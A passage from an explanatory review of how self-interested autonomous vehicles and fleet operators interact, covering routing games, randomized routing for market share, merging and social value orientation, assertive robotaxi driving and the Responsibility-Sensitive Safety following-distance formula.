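The 1/2 in the formula is the most a traveller can gain in a day, by spending half an hour on the fast road instead of an hour on the slow one. During the punishment even the fast road takes F hours, so the traveller loses at least F − 3/4 hours a day compared with the plan. With four equal companies, F is 0.8 and the loss is 0.05 hours a day, so the punishment must last 12 days. With ten companies, five days are enough.

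The threat works only if F is at least 3/4. If F is lower, a passenger could ignore the assigned route, take the fast road every day, and spend less than 0.75 hours on each trip, even if the punishment never ended. To deter her, the companies would have to put more than F on the fast road, a collective punishment in which some company would lengthen its own passengers' trips along with everyone else's.

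Two companies can't reach the threshold, since their F is at most 2/3. Three equal companies are exactly at the threshold, and Geffner and colleagues show that a modified punishment works for them. The plan also works if every company has less than a quarter of the traffic, and it never works if one has more than half. Between these cases, the result depends on the exact shares. Shares of 40, 30, 15 and 15 percent give an F of about 0.77, just above the threshold, while the 60-20-20 market gives 0.7, which is too low.

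Competition is necessary for the optimum in this sense only if passengers can override their routes. If they can't, a monopolist chooses the even split without any threat. Two companies could also keep to the even split, because a company that broke it would save its passengers about 0.03 hours each on the first day but delay them by almost as much on each day of punishment. Two days of punishment would therefore deter a patient company. This makes the case for having many companies stronger for private cars that the owner can take over than for taxis with no controls. Taxi passengers can still switch companies, but this model fixes each company's share of the traffic.

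The plan also requires companies to care enough about the future. They must care more as violations pile up, because a company already facing months of punishment has less to lose by cheating again. In the proof, the required patience therefore depends on what has happened so far, and no single level is enough for every possible history.

Companies must also be able to see how much traffic is on each road. They don't need to know who broke the plan, but if they can identify the cars, they can use milder punishments and let offenders make amends by taking the slow road for a while. In the model, extra traffic on the fast road always means that somebody cheated. On a real street, the cause could instead be something like a nearby concert, and companies that couldn't tell the difference would punish each other when nobody had cheated.

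Geffner and colleagues model only autonomous cars. They argue that human drivers always take the same routes, so the planners can treat them as part of the road. But if the companies moved half their cars off Pigou's fast road, any human drivers on the slow road would have a reason to switch to it. The companies would also have to be large, and Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, judge that even in cities such as Los Angeles and Beijing, AVs are still too small a share of traffic to influence routing much. Geffner and colleagues offer no evidence that real operators follow such a plan or could. Their proof covers only Pigou's network, and they conjecture that similar thresholds exist on others.

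The plan resembles tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without a formal agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Companies that can watch and punish each other's routing might be able to keep fares high in the same way. The routing model doesn't include fares, so it isn't evidence either way, but a regulator could not assume that all cooperation between fleets is good for passengers.

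### Random routes as a way to win customers

A company that earns more by having more customers wants its service to be better than the alternative, which it can achieve by making the alternative worse. It therefore doesn't necessarily want short trips for everyone. In their paper on market share, Jamróz and colleagues imagine a city where every car has a self-driving mode. Each morning, the owner either drives and picks a route or hands the car over to a fleet operator, who picks one.

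Owners differ in how they feel about being driven, so the model multiplies each owner's travel time in the fleet by a personal factor. Someone who enjoys reading on the way might have a factor of 0.7, so that ten minutes in the fleet feel like seven minutes of driving. Someone who distrusts the technology might have a factor of 1.3. If the operator's routes are predictable, people with a factor above 1 will never join, because they can always drive themselves down the faster road.

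The paper's example has two identical roads, each of which takes 1 + q when a fraction q of the cars uses it. Ninety percent of owners have a factor of 0.7, 10 percent have a factor of 1.3, and all of them start in the fleet. Every morning the operator tosses a coin to decide which road the 90 percent will use, and sends the reluctant 10 percent down the other. The reluctant owners' trip takes 1.1, which feels like 1.43 to them. The others' trip takes 1.9, which feels like 1.33. Anyone who leaves the fleet has to pick a road without knowing how the coin fell, and their trip will take 1.5 on average, so nobody leaves.

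If the operator split the cars evenly, every trip would take 1.5. The coin toss raises the average to 1.82, about a fifth more. The people who like the fleet bear all of the increase, and to them an even split would feel like 1.05 instead of 1.33. But they can't get an even split by leaving the fleet one at a time, since each person who leaves has to guess which road to take and gets a trip of 1.5.

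Jamróz and colleagues also describe how an operator could reach this position. The operator first copies the routes people already take, and the 90 percent who like being driven join. It then sends all of its cars down one randomly chosen road each day. The remaining drivers find one road nearly empty and the other jammed, and can't tell beforehand which will be which. Finally, the operator offers them the clear road every day, and they join too.

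The uncertainty hurts independent drivers more than the average delay indicates. If a driver minds a minute of lateness twice as much as a minute of earliness, and each road is jammed on half of all days, the driver should leave early enough for the jam every day. This holds whenever jams occur on more than a third of days. Members of the fleet don't need this margin, because the operator knows where the jam will be and can time their pickups to match.

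All this depends on independent drivers not finding out which road is jammed. A driver who checks live traffic before leaving would avoid many of the jams, at least once the first fleet cars had slowed the road down. The operator also needs to know how each customer feels about being driven, which Jamróz and colleagues concede it would have to estimate. The example shows only that an operator could have a reason to create unpredictable traffic.

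### Two fleets that both randomize

The 2026 paper by Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski adds a second operator. Its title calls random routing "market efficient", meaning good at winning customers, but its findings about traffic are no more favourable than the earlier paper's.

The simulation has 200 car owners, two identical roads and 300 days. When the cars are split evenly between the roads, every trip takes 10 minutes. The two operators are paid from traffic taxes in proportion to their number of users, so they can't compete on price. Each promises every owner an average travel time, and owners weigh the promise by how well the operator has kept its past promises. Most owners have a factor below 1, with a mean of 0.7, but the factors vary widely and differ slightly between the two operators.

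One strategy divides the fleet evenly between the roads and lets members take turns. Two others pick a fast road at random each day and reserve it for the members most likely to leave. In the more refined of these, the operator keeps a record for each member and gives them the fast road only as often as they need it to stay. With only one fleet, both randomizing strategies won more customers than the even split, and the refined version won the most.

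The operators also did better when they lied about trip times. A randomizing fleet that promised 5-minute trips, the time on an empty road, gained a lasting advantage over one that promised a realistic 10 minutes. For the fleet that split its cars evenly, lying helped only until customers noticed.

With two operators, randomizing won slightly more customers than an even split when the rival split its cars evenly. When the rival already randomized, randomizing wasn't clearly better than an even split. The paper nevertheless concludes that once one operator randomizes, the other can't stay competitive with an even split, which is a stronger claim than its own comparison supports. The effect on traffic was clearer. Average travel times rose and varied much more from day to day whenever either operator randomized.

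Jamróz and colleagues then made the operators' income depend partly on market share and partly on how close the whole city's average travel time was to the optimum. When the two parts had about equal weight, the even split became the better strategy. Like tolls, this payment scheme is a way to make companies count the delay they impose on others. It assumes that the city pays the operators, so a company that depends on fares would need some other incentive.

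The researchers repeated part of the work in the traffic simulator SUMO, with 150 cars and two routes with stop signs. A randomizing fleet again won more customers than one that split its cars evenly. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on one smooth formula for delay. The researchers also infer that the results are likely to hold in real cities, but a real city has many more routes, and its drivers have different destinations.

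### Empty cars and larger fleets

Companies also compete by having a car nearby when somebody wants one. Wang, Correia and Lin (2026), in *Autonomous taxi fleet relocation*, simulated a morning in The Hague with three taxi companies, each with about 830 single-seat AVs. The road network and the 25,800 trips came from data on the city. Each traveller requests a taxi from a particular company and drives a private car if none is available, so the companies share the roads but don't take each other's customers.

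Only one of the three companies repositioned its idle cars. Every 15 minutes, it compared each district's share of idle cars with its expected share of requests, and sent surplus cars to the nearest district that was short.

| | Repositioning company | Other two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait (minutes) | 7.55 | 8.57 and 8.63 |
| Trips served | 6,367 | 6,106 and 6,093 |
| Empty distance to pick-ups (km) | 8,318 | 9,482 and 9,527 |
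| Repositioning distance (km) | 1,745 | 0 |
| Profit with distance-based fares (euros) | 15,182 | 13,084 and 13,034 |

Shorter drives to pick-ups offset about two thirds of the distance that repositioning added. The company's cars drove about 6 percent farther without passengers than a rival's, and its profit was 16 percent higher. The extra driving also came at convenient times, before 7:30 and after 11:00, because nearly every car was busy between those hours and none were left to reposition.

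That timing depends on the fleets being short of cars at the busiest hours. A company with cars to spare then could reposition them and add to the rush-hour traffic. Wang and colleagues didn't test what happens when all three companies reposition. The others could probably make similar gains, since customers in this model don't switch companies. In a real market, though, some of the benefit might come from reaching a customer before a rival does. Companies would then have a reason to send more empty cars to busy districts than the passengers there need.

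In a separate experiment, one company enlarged its fleet by about 60 percent while its rivals' fleets stayed the same size. The company served roughly 22 percent more trips, so each of its cars served fewer trips on average. Average travel time rose from about 20.5 minutes to more than 24 for the customers of all three companies, and the rivals' customers also waited longer for a taxi. The expanding company's customers waited 9.1 minutes, the same as before, although an expansion half as large had cut their wait to 8.7 minutes. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies may expand for profit at their competitors' expense, and recommend that cities regulate fleet sizes.

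They attribute the longer trips to the additional taxis, but this can't be the whole explanation. In their model, a traveller who doesn't get a taxi drives a private car, so each extra taxi trip should replace a car trip. The three fleets' combined empty distance also fell slightly when the one fleet grew. The extra taxis may have concentrated traffic at the worst time or on the busiest streets, but the published totals don't show whether they did. The four-minute delay is weak grounds for limiting fleet size until somebody traces where it arose.

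## Merging and yielding between self-interested vehicles

A merging driver affects two or three cars for a few seconds and may make one of them brake hard, whereas a driver who picks a crowded route slightly delays a great many people. Researchers disagree about how much harm self-interest does at the scale of a merge. Some hold that self-interested cars already drive almost as efficiently as centrally controlled ones. Others think that an AV needs some concern for nearby drivers built into its goals.

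Suppose two cars reach a merge at the same moment. Giving way would delay the motorway car by 6 seconds and the ramp car by 2, so it is best if the ramp car waits. But if the ramp car will go regardless, the motorway car can only wait or crash, so the opposite order is also an equilibrium. That order wastes 4 seconds, which neither car can recover by changing only its own action.

### Driving as a congestion game

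Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, calculate a price of anarchy for encounters like this one. They divide the road into small cells, perhaps half a metre square, and time into short steps. Cars compete for cells at particular moments, as commuters compete for roads. Each car chooses its whole path and timing in advance and keeps to them whatever the others do.

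A car's cost has two parts. The personal cost depends only on its own path and covers things like travel time and hard acceleration. The proximity cost depends on how close the car comes to others, measured by the grid cells they share. To capture near misses as well as crashes, Zanardi and colleagues stack several copies of the grid. On the first copy a car takes up roughly its own area, on the next everything within, say, 3.5 metres, and on the last everything within 6 metres. Two cars 8 metres apart overlap only on the last copy. As they get closer, they share more cells on more copies, and the cost rises for both.

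The cost of a cell grows as the number of cars using it raised to the power d. If d is 1, every additional car adds the same amount. If d is 2 or 3, each car adds more than the one before, which fits a driver who can tolerate one close neighbour but not four.

An equilibrium always exists in this game, and Zanardi and colleagues limit how bad the worst one can be. Their limit depends on d and on a number α*, which measures how much personal costs matter compared with proximity costs. It is the largest number for which every driver's personal cost is at least α* times that driver's proximity cost, at every equilibrium and at the optimum. When d is 1, their formula simplifies to

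price of anarchy ≤ 1 + 3/(2 + 3α*).

| Power d | Limit if α* = 0 | Limit if α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 10.5 |

Even the bound of 2.5 is well above the 4/3 that Roughgarden and Tardos proved for roads where delay grows linearly with traffic, because a single car is no longer a negligible part of the traffic. The guarantee weakens quickly as d grows, meaning as drivers become more sensitive to the number of cars around them. Zanardi and colleagues expect d to be small in practice, and note that the usual formulas for proximity costs assume it is 1.

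Larger personal costs strengthen the guarantee, since a driver who cares mostly about speed and comfort is less affected by what the others do. But some of this improvement is only arithmetic. In the merge above, the worse order causes 6 seconds of waiting and the better one causes 2, a ratio of 3. If each car also needs 10 seconds to drive through the area, the totals become 26 and 22 seconds. The ratio falls to 1.18, but the worse order still adds 4 seconds of delay.

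### Cars that react to each other

Real cars adjust their path as they drive, so Zanardi and colleagues also trained simulated cars to observe their surroundings and respond. Two to four cars met at an intersection or a merge. Each car could see others within 50 metres and repeatedly chose whether to keep its lane, slow down or change lanes. Its reward depended on its own closeness to other cars, travel time, hard acceleration, crashes and arrival.

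In most training runs, each car learned separately from its own reward. In others, a central controller learned to drive all the cars together. The researchers then divided the total cost of the worst run in which cars learned separately by that of the best run they found.

| | 2 cars | 3 cars | 4 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Merge | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

Each figure is based on five to ten runs that settled into stable behaviour. Separate runs often produced different orders of crossing, which Zanardi and colleagues call "driving cultures". They conclude that selfish cars can drive very efficiently without a central controller. Training a central controller also takes far more computation as the number of cars grows.

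Zanardi and colleagues acknowledge that the true ratios must be higher, because a handful of runs won't include every equilibrium. The experiments also don't confirm the theoretical limit, which applies only to cars with fixed paths. Cars that react can also threaten each other, which can sustain outcomes that cars with fixed paths can't. The companies in Geffner and colleagues' model do this when they punish a rival for crowding the fast road. Zanardi and colleagues leave a limit for reactive cars to later work.

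In these experiments, the cars also trained with the partners they would later meet. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020) shows how much that can matter. In its simulation, a car shares a short stretch of road with up to ten others, and many cars on the left need to go right while many on the right need to go left. A car earns 100 points for reaching its destination and loses 500 for a collision. Smaller reward terms depend on its speed, steering and lane position, but none depends on other cars' trips.

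Cars with hand-written rules reached their destinations in 63 percent of tests and collided in about 1 percent. A policy trained among them succeeded in 95 percent. But when Tang replaced half of the rule-based cars with learned ones, the policy's success rate fell to 77 percent and it collided in 12 percent of tests. He then added earlier versions of the learned policy to the training traffic in stages. The final version succeeded in 98 percent of tests in mixed traffic made up mostly of learned cars, and collided in 1.4 percent. It had learned to yield and to signal, although training did not reward yielding and slightly penalized having the turn signal on.

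So a selfish reward can produce polite driving if the penalty for collisions is large enough. The driving was still unsafe, because the final version collided in 6 percent of tests when all the other cars were rule-based. Tang blames the rule-based cars for most of the collisions between the two kinds of car, but an AV on a public road will also meet drivers who make mistakes.

### Sorting into lanes

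In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) argue that self-driving cars trying to increase their own speed can rearrange traffic so that human drivers benefit too. They call this collective rationality.

The potential gain comes from differences in following distance. Chen and colleagues assume that a human driver stays at least 1.5 seconds behind any car. An AV stays 1.25 seconds behind a human driver but only 1 second behind another AV, with which it can communicate. If half the cars are AVs and the order is random, the average gap is about 1.31 seconds. If the AVs all drive in a row, the average falls to 1.25 seconds, and the road can carry up to 5 percent more cars.

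An earlier bargaining model by the same group makes this precise. It first calculates the speed at which everyone would travel if AVs and human drivers were fully mixed, then the smallest share of the road's width that each group would need to reach that speed by itself. If AVs would need 50 percent and human drivers 42 percent, the remaining 8 percent is the cooperation surplus, and by dividing it both groups can go faster than in mixed traffic. If the two shares add up to more than the whole road, there is no surplus and mixing is better.

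The bargaining model shows that both groups could gain by separating, but it doesn't show that cars responding only to nearby traffic would separate. Chen and colleagues tested whether they would on a simulated three-lane ring road 1,000 metres long. They tried four traffic densities, from roughly 45 to 130 cars on the ring, with AVs making up a quarter, half or three quarters of the cars. They left out fully congested traffic, where a surplus is less likely. Standard formulas governed how closely all the cars followed each other and when the human drivers changed lanes. The AVs learned when to change lanes, and each earned a reward for its own speed, minus a penalty for every lane change.

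After training, the AVs changed lanes less often than under the simulator's standard rule, and the human drivers changed lanes more often. In one run where three quarters of the vehicles were AVs, the AVs gradually took over the left and middle lanes and formed platoons, while more human drivers moved to the right. By the end, the two groups shared only the middle lane, where the AVs drove together.

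Chen and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain the sorting. AVs that stay in their lanes make it easier for others to change lanes. Human drivers respond by moving out of lanes that AVs have filled, which leaves more AVs following one another. To check this, the researchers built a score that combines how many AVs drive in platoons with how far the positions of AVs and human-driven vehicles differ. The score generally rose over time, except in the lightest traffic with the fewest AVs, where everyone already had enough room. Higher scores also tended to go with a larger predicted surplus (correlation 0.53).

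The road's maximum flow rose by 90 vehicles per hour per lane when a quarter of vehicles were AVs, 130 when half were, and 98 when three quarters were. Chen and colleagues estimate that human drivers received 65 percent of the surplus and AVs 35 percent, the split at which the bargaining model best matches the simulated speeds. They suggest that AV passengers may care less about extra speed because they can work or relax on the way, but this can't explain the simulated split because the AVs' reward doesn't include what passengers do with their time.

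Whether these AVs were purely selfish is also debatable. Chen and colleagues describe the lane-change penalty as a way to consider the effect on surrounding traffic, and their explanation of the sorting begins with that penalty. All the AVs belonged to one imaginary company and shared a neural network, so each benefited from what the others had learned.

Not everyone gained in every setting. Chen and colleagues count an outcome as a success if neither group is slower than under the standard rule, but they have to allow a loss of up to 4 percent, or about 1.5 miles per hour, for all twelve settings to pass. Human drivers never lost more than about 1 percent, so the larger losses fell on the AVs, which were rewarded for speed. The AVs also had higher top speeds than the human drivers, so part of the benefit may come from separating fast cars from slow ones.

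Cars on a ring never have to leave it, but on a motorway, a platoon in the left lane would have to cross the human drivers' lane to reach an exit, and a driver joining from a ramp might find the platoon hard to get through. There is some evidence from real traffic, but it concerns cars and trucks. In an earlier study of recorded driving, the group estimated that cars took 81 percent of the surplus and trucks 19 percent.

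### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how much a person weighs someone else's outcome against their own. It is usually an angle φ, and a driver with that angle maximizes

own reward × cos φ + other's reward × sin φ.

At an angle of 0 degrees only the driver's own outcome counts, at 45 degrees both drivers' outcomes count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other driver's counts. A driver with a negative angle would give something up to make the other worse off. If cutting in saves one driver 4 seconds and delays another by 6, the first driver cuts in at angles below about 34 degrees and waits at larger ones.

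Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* how such weights can change the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. For the two thieves in the first section, testifying takes one year off a thief's own jail time and adds fourteen to the other's. Because the harm is so much larger than the gain, a thief with only a little regard for the other, an angle above about 4 degrees, will keep silent whatever the other does.

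Engineers use the angle to predict how human drivers will behave as well as to design AVs. *RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) reports that Schwarting and colleagues did both in 2019. *SocialTraj* (2025) describes a newer system that infers a driver's angle from how the car has moved so far, then uses it to predict where the car will go next. In one example from recorded traffic on Interstate 80, a car travelling at 16 metres per second begins to move into a lane where another is travelling at a steady 7. The system's estimate for the slower driver rises towards 135 degrees, which *SocialTraj* interprets as strong altruism.

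Taken literally, 135 degrees would mean that the driver wants a worse outcome for himself. A simpler explanation is that he was stuck in slow traffic and a gap opened. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises the related objection that a single angle can't separate a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about himself or others, because it records only the ratio of the two concerns. The paper also points out that drivers usually can't see where others are trying to go, so they can consider another driver's safety and comfort but hardly that driver's hidden goals.

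The designer sets the angle for an AV's own behaviour. Poots trained an AV to join a simulated two-lane motorway from a ramp. Half of the human drivers in the lane next to the ramp would not make room during training, and a quarter would not during the tests. The AV's own reward favours driving fast, but no faster than the car ahead. The reward for others favours merging into the middle of a large gap, no slower than the car behind. Poots tested each angle in 100 merges.

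| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merges with hard braking (%) | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Merges far from the middle of the gap (%) | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average merging speed (m/s) | 21.4 | 24.1 | 24.7 |

The selfish AV often pulled in front of faster cars. The fully altruistic AV ignored its own position behind the car ahead, and it was the one that had to brake in four of its seven cases of hard braking. The AV that weighed its own interests and those of others equally did best. In denser traffic it still had no collisions, though hard braking rose to 5 percent.

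With so few cases, the difference between nine and two could be partly luck. The selfish AV also merged more slowly than the considerate one, although it was trained mainly to maximize speed, so its training may not have found the best selfish policy. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the harm that a competent selfish driver would do.

More recent systems extend this regard beyond the neighbouring cars. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) gives each AV a reward that includes the average speed of the whole stretch of road and the queues on both the motorway and the merging lane. The reward includes queues because a fleet rewarded only for motorway speed might keep other cars on the ramp. Ibork and colleagues report safer and smoother merging than with an earlier method, but their AVs also receive traffic data from a roadside unit, so regard for others can't explain all of the improvement.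 *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead balances the merging AV's benefit against that of the cars on the main road.

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies the angle to streams of traffic at a bottleneck. The sine of the angle multiplies the delay that one more vehicle adds to the entire system, including that vehicle's own delay. A vehicle at 90 degrees therefore minimizes total delay and doesn't sacrifice itself as the altruist in Poots's simulation does.

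### When self-interest is enough

Zanardi and colleagues argue that if the price of anarchy is low, self-interested cars needn't work out how cooperative the others are. Poots concludes that an AV which ignores its neighbours is unfit for real roads even if it rarely crashes. Their experiments disagree partly because "selfish" refers to a different reward in each. In the game Zanardi and colleagues analyze, cars that are close to each other both incur a cost. With two cars and d equal to 1, a car that moves closer raises its own cost as much as the other's, so it already takes half the harm into account. Poots's selfish AV loses nothing when the car behind has to brake, unless they collide. That seems closer to a real cut-in, which the passengers in the front car may not even notice.

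Regard for others also wouldn't remove all of the inefficiency that Zanardi and colleagues measured. If both drivers in the opening example have an angle of 45 degrees, the worse order, in which the ramp car goes while the motorway car waits, is still an equilibrium. If the ramp driver alone switched to waiting, both cars would stand still and the total delay would grow. Two fully altruistic drivers could even wait for each other indefinitely. Since the learned runs differed in who went first, some of their inefficiency was probably a coordination failure, which drivers need a convention to avoid.

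The case for making AVs consider other drivers is somewhat stronger in route choice. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that AVs found the optimum faster when their reward included their effect on others. A bad merge can also delay many drivers if hard braking passes back through a line of cars. Poots's reward counts only one car ahead and one behind, and the experiments by Zanardi and colleagues involve at most four cars, so neither would capture much of that delay. Self-interest is therefore least likely to be enough on a busy road, where many of the people who lose time are out of the merging driver's sight.

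Other road users can learn to take advantage of considerate AVs. Tang warns that a policy trained among cars that always yield will become extremely aggressive. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* cites several studies suggesting that human drivers and pedestrians also act with impunity around AVs they know to be cautious. An AV at 45 degrees goes first when it has more to gain, but a driver who refuses to brake can still force it to choose between yielding and having an accident. A driver can do the same to a selfish AV that tries to avoid collisions.

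Whether a company would choose a considerate setting depends partly on its passengers. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) found in a representative German survey that people were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. However, the survey asked how AVs should drive, and it is easier to be generous when answering that question than when accepting a slower trip.

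## Following distance, assertive driving and safety limits

A fleet operator can shorten its trips by having its cars merge into smaller gaps, set off sooner at junctions and leave others less room to cut in. Its passengers save time, but other road users bear part of the extra risk and braking. Suppose bold driving by one company saves its passengers 20 seconds per trip and delays its rival's passengers by 30. Each company then gains by driving boldly whatever the other does, but if both do, every trip takes 10 seconds longer.

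These figures are invented, and the real ones would depend on the kind of bold driving. Following more closely saves almost no time by itself, because a car in a line of traffic moves at the speed of the line. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a driver who closes the gap from 40 metres to 22 arrives 0.9 seconds sooner, however long the trip is. Following closely saves more time by reducing how often other drivers cut in. When someone cuts in front of a car that keeps a 40-metre gap, that car drops back by the gap plus the length of the new car, which delays it by about 2.3 seconds. If twenty drivers do this and none moves out again, its passenger loses about 45 seconds.

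Short gaps also have both good and bad effects on others. They let more cars fit on the road, which helps everyone behind. But a car with little room in front has to brake whenever the car ahead slows, and it is more likely to hit that car in an emergency. Bold merging is closer to a pure social dilemma, since the merging car saves time and the driver behind has to brake.

### What Waymo and Tesla have said

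Waymo's taxis were long known in San Francisco for letting everyone else go first. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, reported that this had changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

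Bindley's examples vary in seriousness. A driver saw two Waymos weave through a two-lane tunnel, changing lanes at the same time. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and moments later changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. In San Bruno, police saw one make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over, though officers in California could not yet cite a car without a driver. One resident passed on a friend's account of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, but Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

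WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo's explanation in the article is that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable.

Waymo has confirmed that it made its cars more assertive, but nothing it has said shows that competition was the reason. Bindley's statement that the cars now put their own needs first is her interpretation. A company would make many of the same changes whether it was trying to beat its rivals or to avoid blocking the street. Ludwick's remark about expansion points to a commercial motive, but a monopolist would have that motive too.

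Some of the incidents may have nothing to do with assertiveness. Ludwick would not discuss particular cases, and a car that makes an illegal U-turn may have missed the sign. In November 2026, a Waymo on a Californian freeway tried to get past a line of police cars holding back traffic while officers cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the car edging towards an opening, hesitating, and falling back into line once officers had closed the gap. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan attributes this to software that failed to recognise an unusual situation, which fits the hesitation better than assertiveness does, though the same behaviour would look pushy in a human driver.

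Tesla's motive is clearer. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system needs a human at the wheel, so a car using it isn't an AV as defined here, but the driver can choose how boldly the car drives. In October 2025 Tesla added a setting called "Mad Max". According to the release note reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the car drives faster and changes lanes more often in this setting than in the existing "Hurry" setting. MotorBiscuit reports that Tesla reposted a customer's recommendation of the mode for anyone running late. The repost advertises a shorter trip to the person who chooses the setting, but it doesn't show that Tesla was responding to a rival.

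The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about "Mad Max" mode. Claims Journal (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the human driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD), after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025) classes the mode as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm, but notes that nobody had reported any.

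Regulators have restricted Waymo more severely for other reasons. Hogan reports that California barred its taxis from freeways in November 2026 because of how they behaved around closed lanes, construction zones and the police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall.

Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, reports an analysis by the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymos are in crashes 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers. Those human drivers include drunk and reckless ones, and some safety experts would prefer to compare Waymo with careful drivers. The comparison also doesn't show whether the more assertive software is safer or more dangerous than the polite version was, and it leaves out near misses, such as when a driver brakes hard to avoid a crash.

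### When everyone knows the car will stop

A car that always gives way also has a problem. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball modelled it as a game between a pedestrian at a crosswalk and an approaching car. Each does better by going first, but both do worst if neither gives way. Like the merge in the previous section, the game has two equilibria: the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on.

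Suppose a pedestrian considers being hit ten million times as bad as having to wait. She will step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in ten million. Human drivers may be looking at their phones, drunk, or unwilling to stop, so she waits until she is sure. If she believes that an AV will always see her and brake, she can cross whenever she likes. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to act with impunity around AVs. This could make city neighbourhoods better for walking, but it could also make AVs so slow there that fewer people want to use them.

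Whether this counts as exploitation depends on who had priority. The law usually favours pedestrians at a marked crosswalk, so an AV that always stops there is giving them the right of way that human drivers often deny them. A pedestrian who steps out in the middle of the block usually doesn't have priority, and could be exploiting the AV's caution.

The evidence from streets is mixed. The studies in the previous section suggest that drivers and pedestrians take advantage of cars they know to be cautious. But in the 2016 field study *Ghost Driver*, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat, and pedestrians mostly treated the apparently driverless car like any other, except when it moved into the crosswalk as they were about to cross. These people were meeting such a car for the first time, whereas Millard-Ball's prediction concerns people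 who have learned from experience that the car will stop. A better test is a city like San Francisco, where residents have had years to learn this. Bindley's pedestrian was startled when a Waymo accelerated behind him, which shows he had come to expect caution, though he was only using a crosswalk.

Creeping forward might discourage pedestrians from stepping out, but only until they learn that the car always stops. To keep the threat credible, a company would have to let its cars be slightly dangerous, which no regulator is likely to permit. The company could instead rely on the law, for instance by giving the police video of the worst offenders.

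### A minimum gap with a proof

If boldness and caution both have a price, it helps to know how bold a car can be before it is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed an answer called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. They start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and try to turn it into conditions that a computer can check. There are five rules:

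1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way when someone else fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules. A car that follows them can still be in a crash that someone else causes. For example, if it is boxed in on a motorway, it can do nothing if the driver beside it swerves.

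Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer a proof to road statistics because statistics would require too much driving. Human drivers cause roughly one fatal crash per million hours of driving. To show that an AV is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and it could have to start again after any change to the planning software.

The rule about the car in front leads to a formula. Imagine that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The minimum gap that avoids a collision is

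d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, and ρ (rho) the response time. During the response time the rear car accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking it assumes the front car can manage.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, it travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe following distance then depends on how hard the rear car can reliably brake.

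| | Rear braking 4 m/s² | Rear braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled before braking (m) | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| Braking distance from 21 m/s (m) | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| Front car's stopping distance (m) | 25 | 25 |
| Minimum gap (m) | 40.4 | 22 |
| Lane capacity (cars an hour) | 1,590 | 2,670 |

The capacities assume that each car is 5 metres long and follows at exactly the minimum gap. Changing one assumption about brakes raises the lane's capacity by two thirds.

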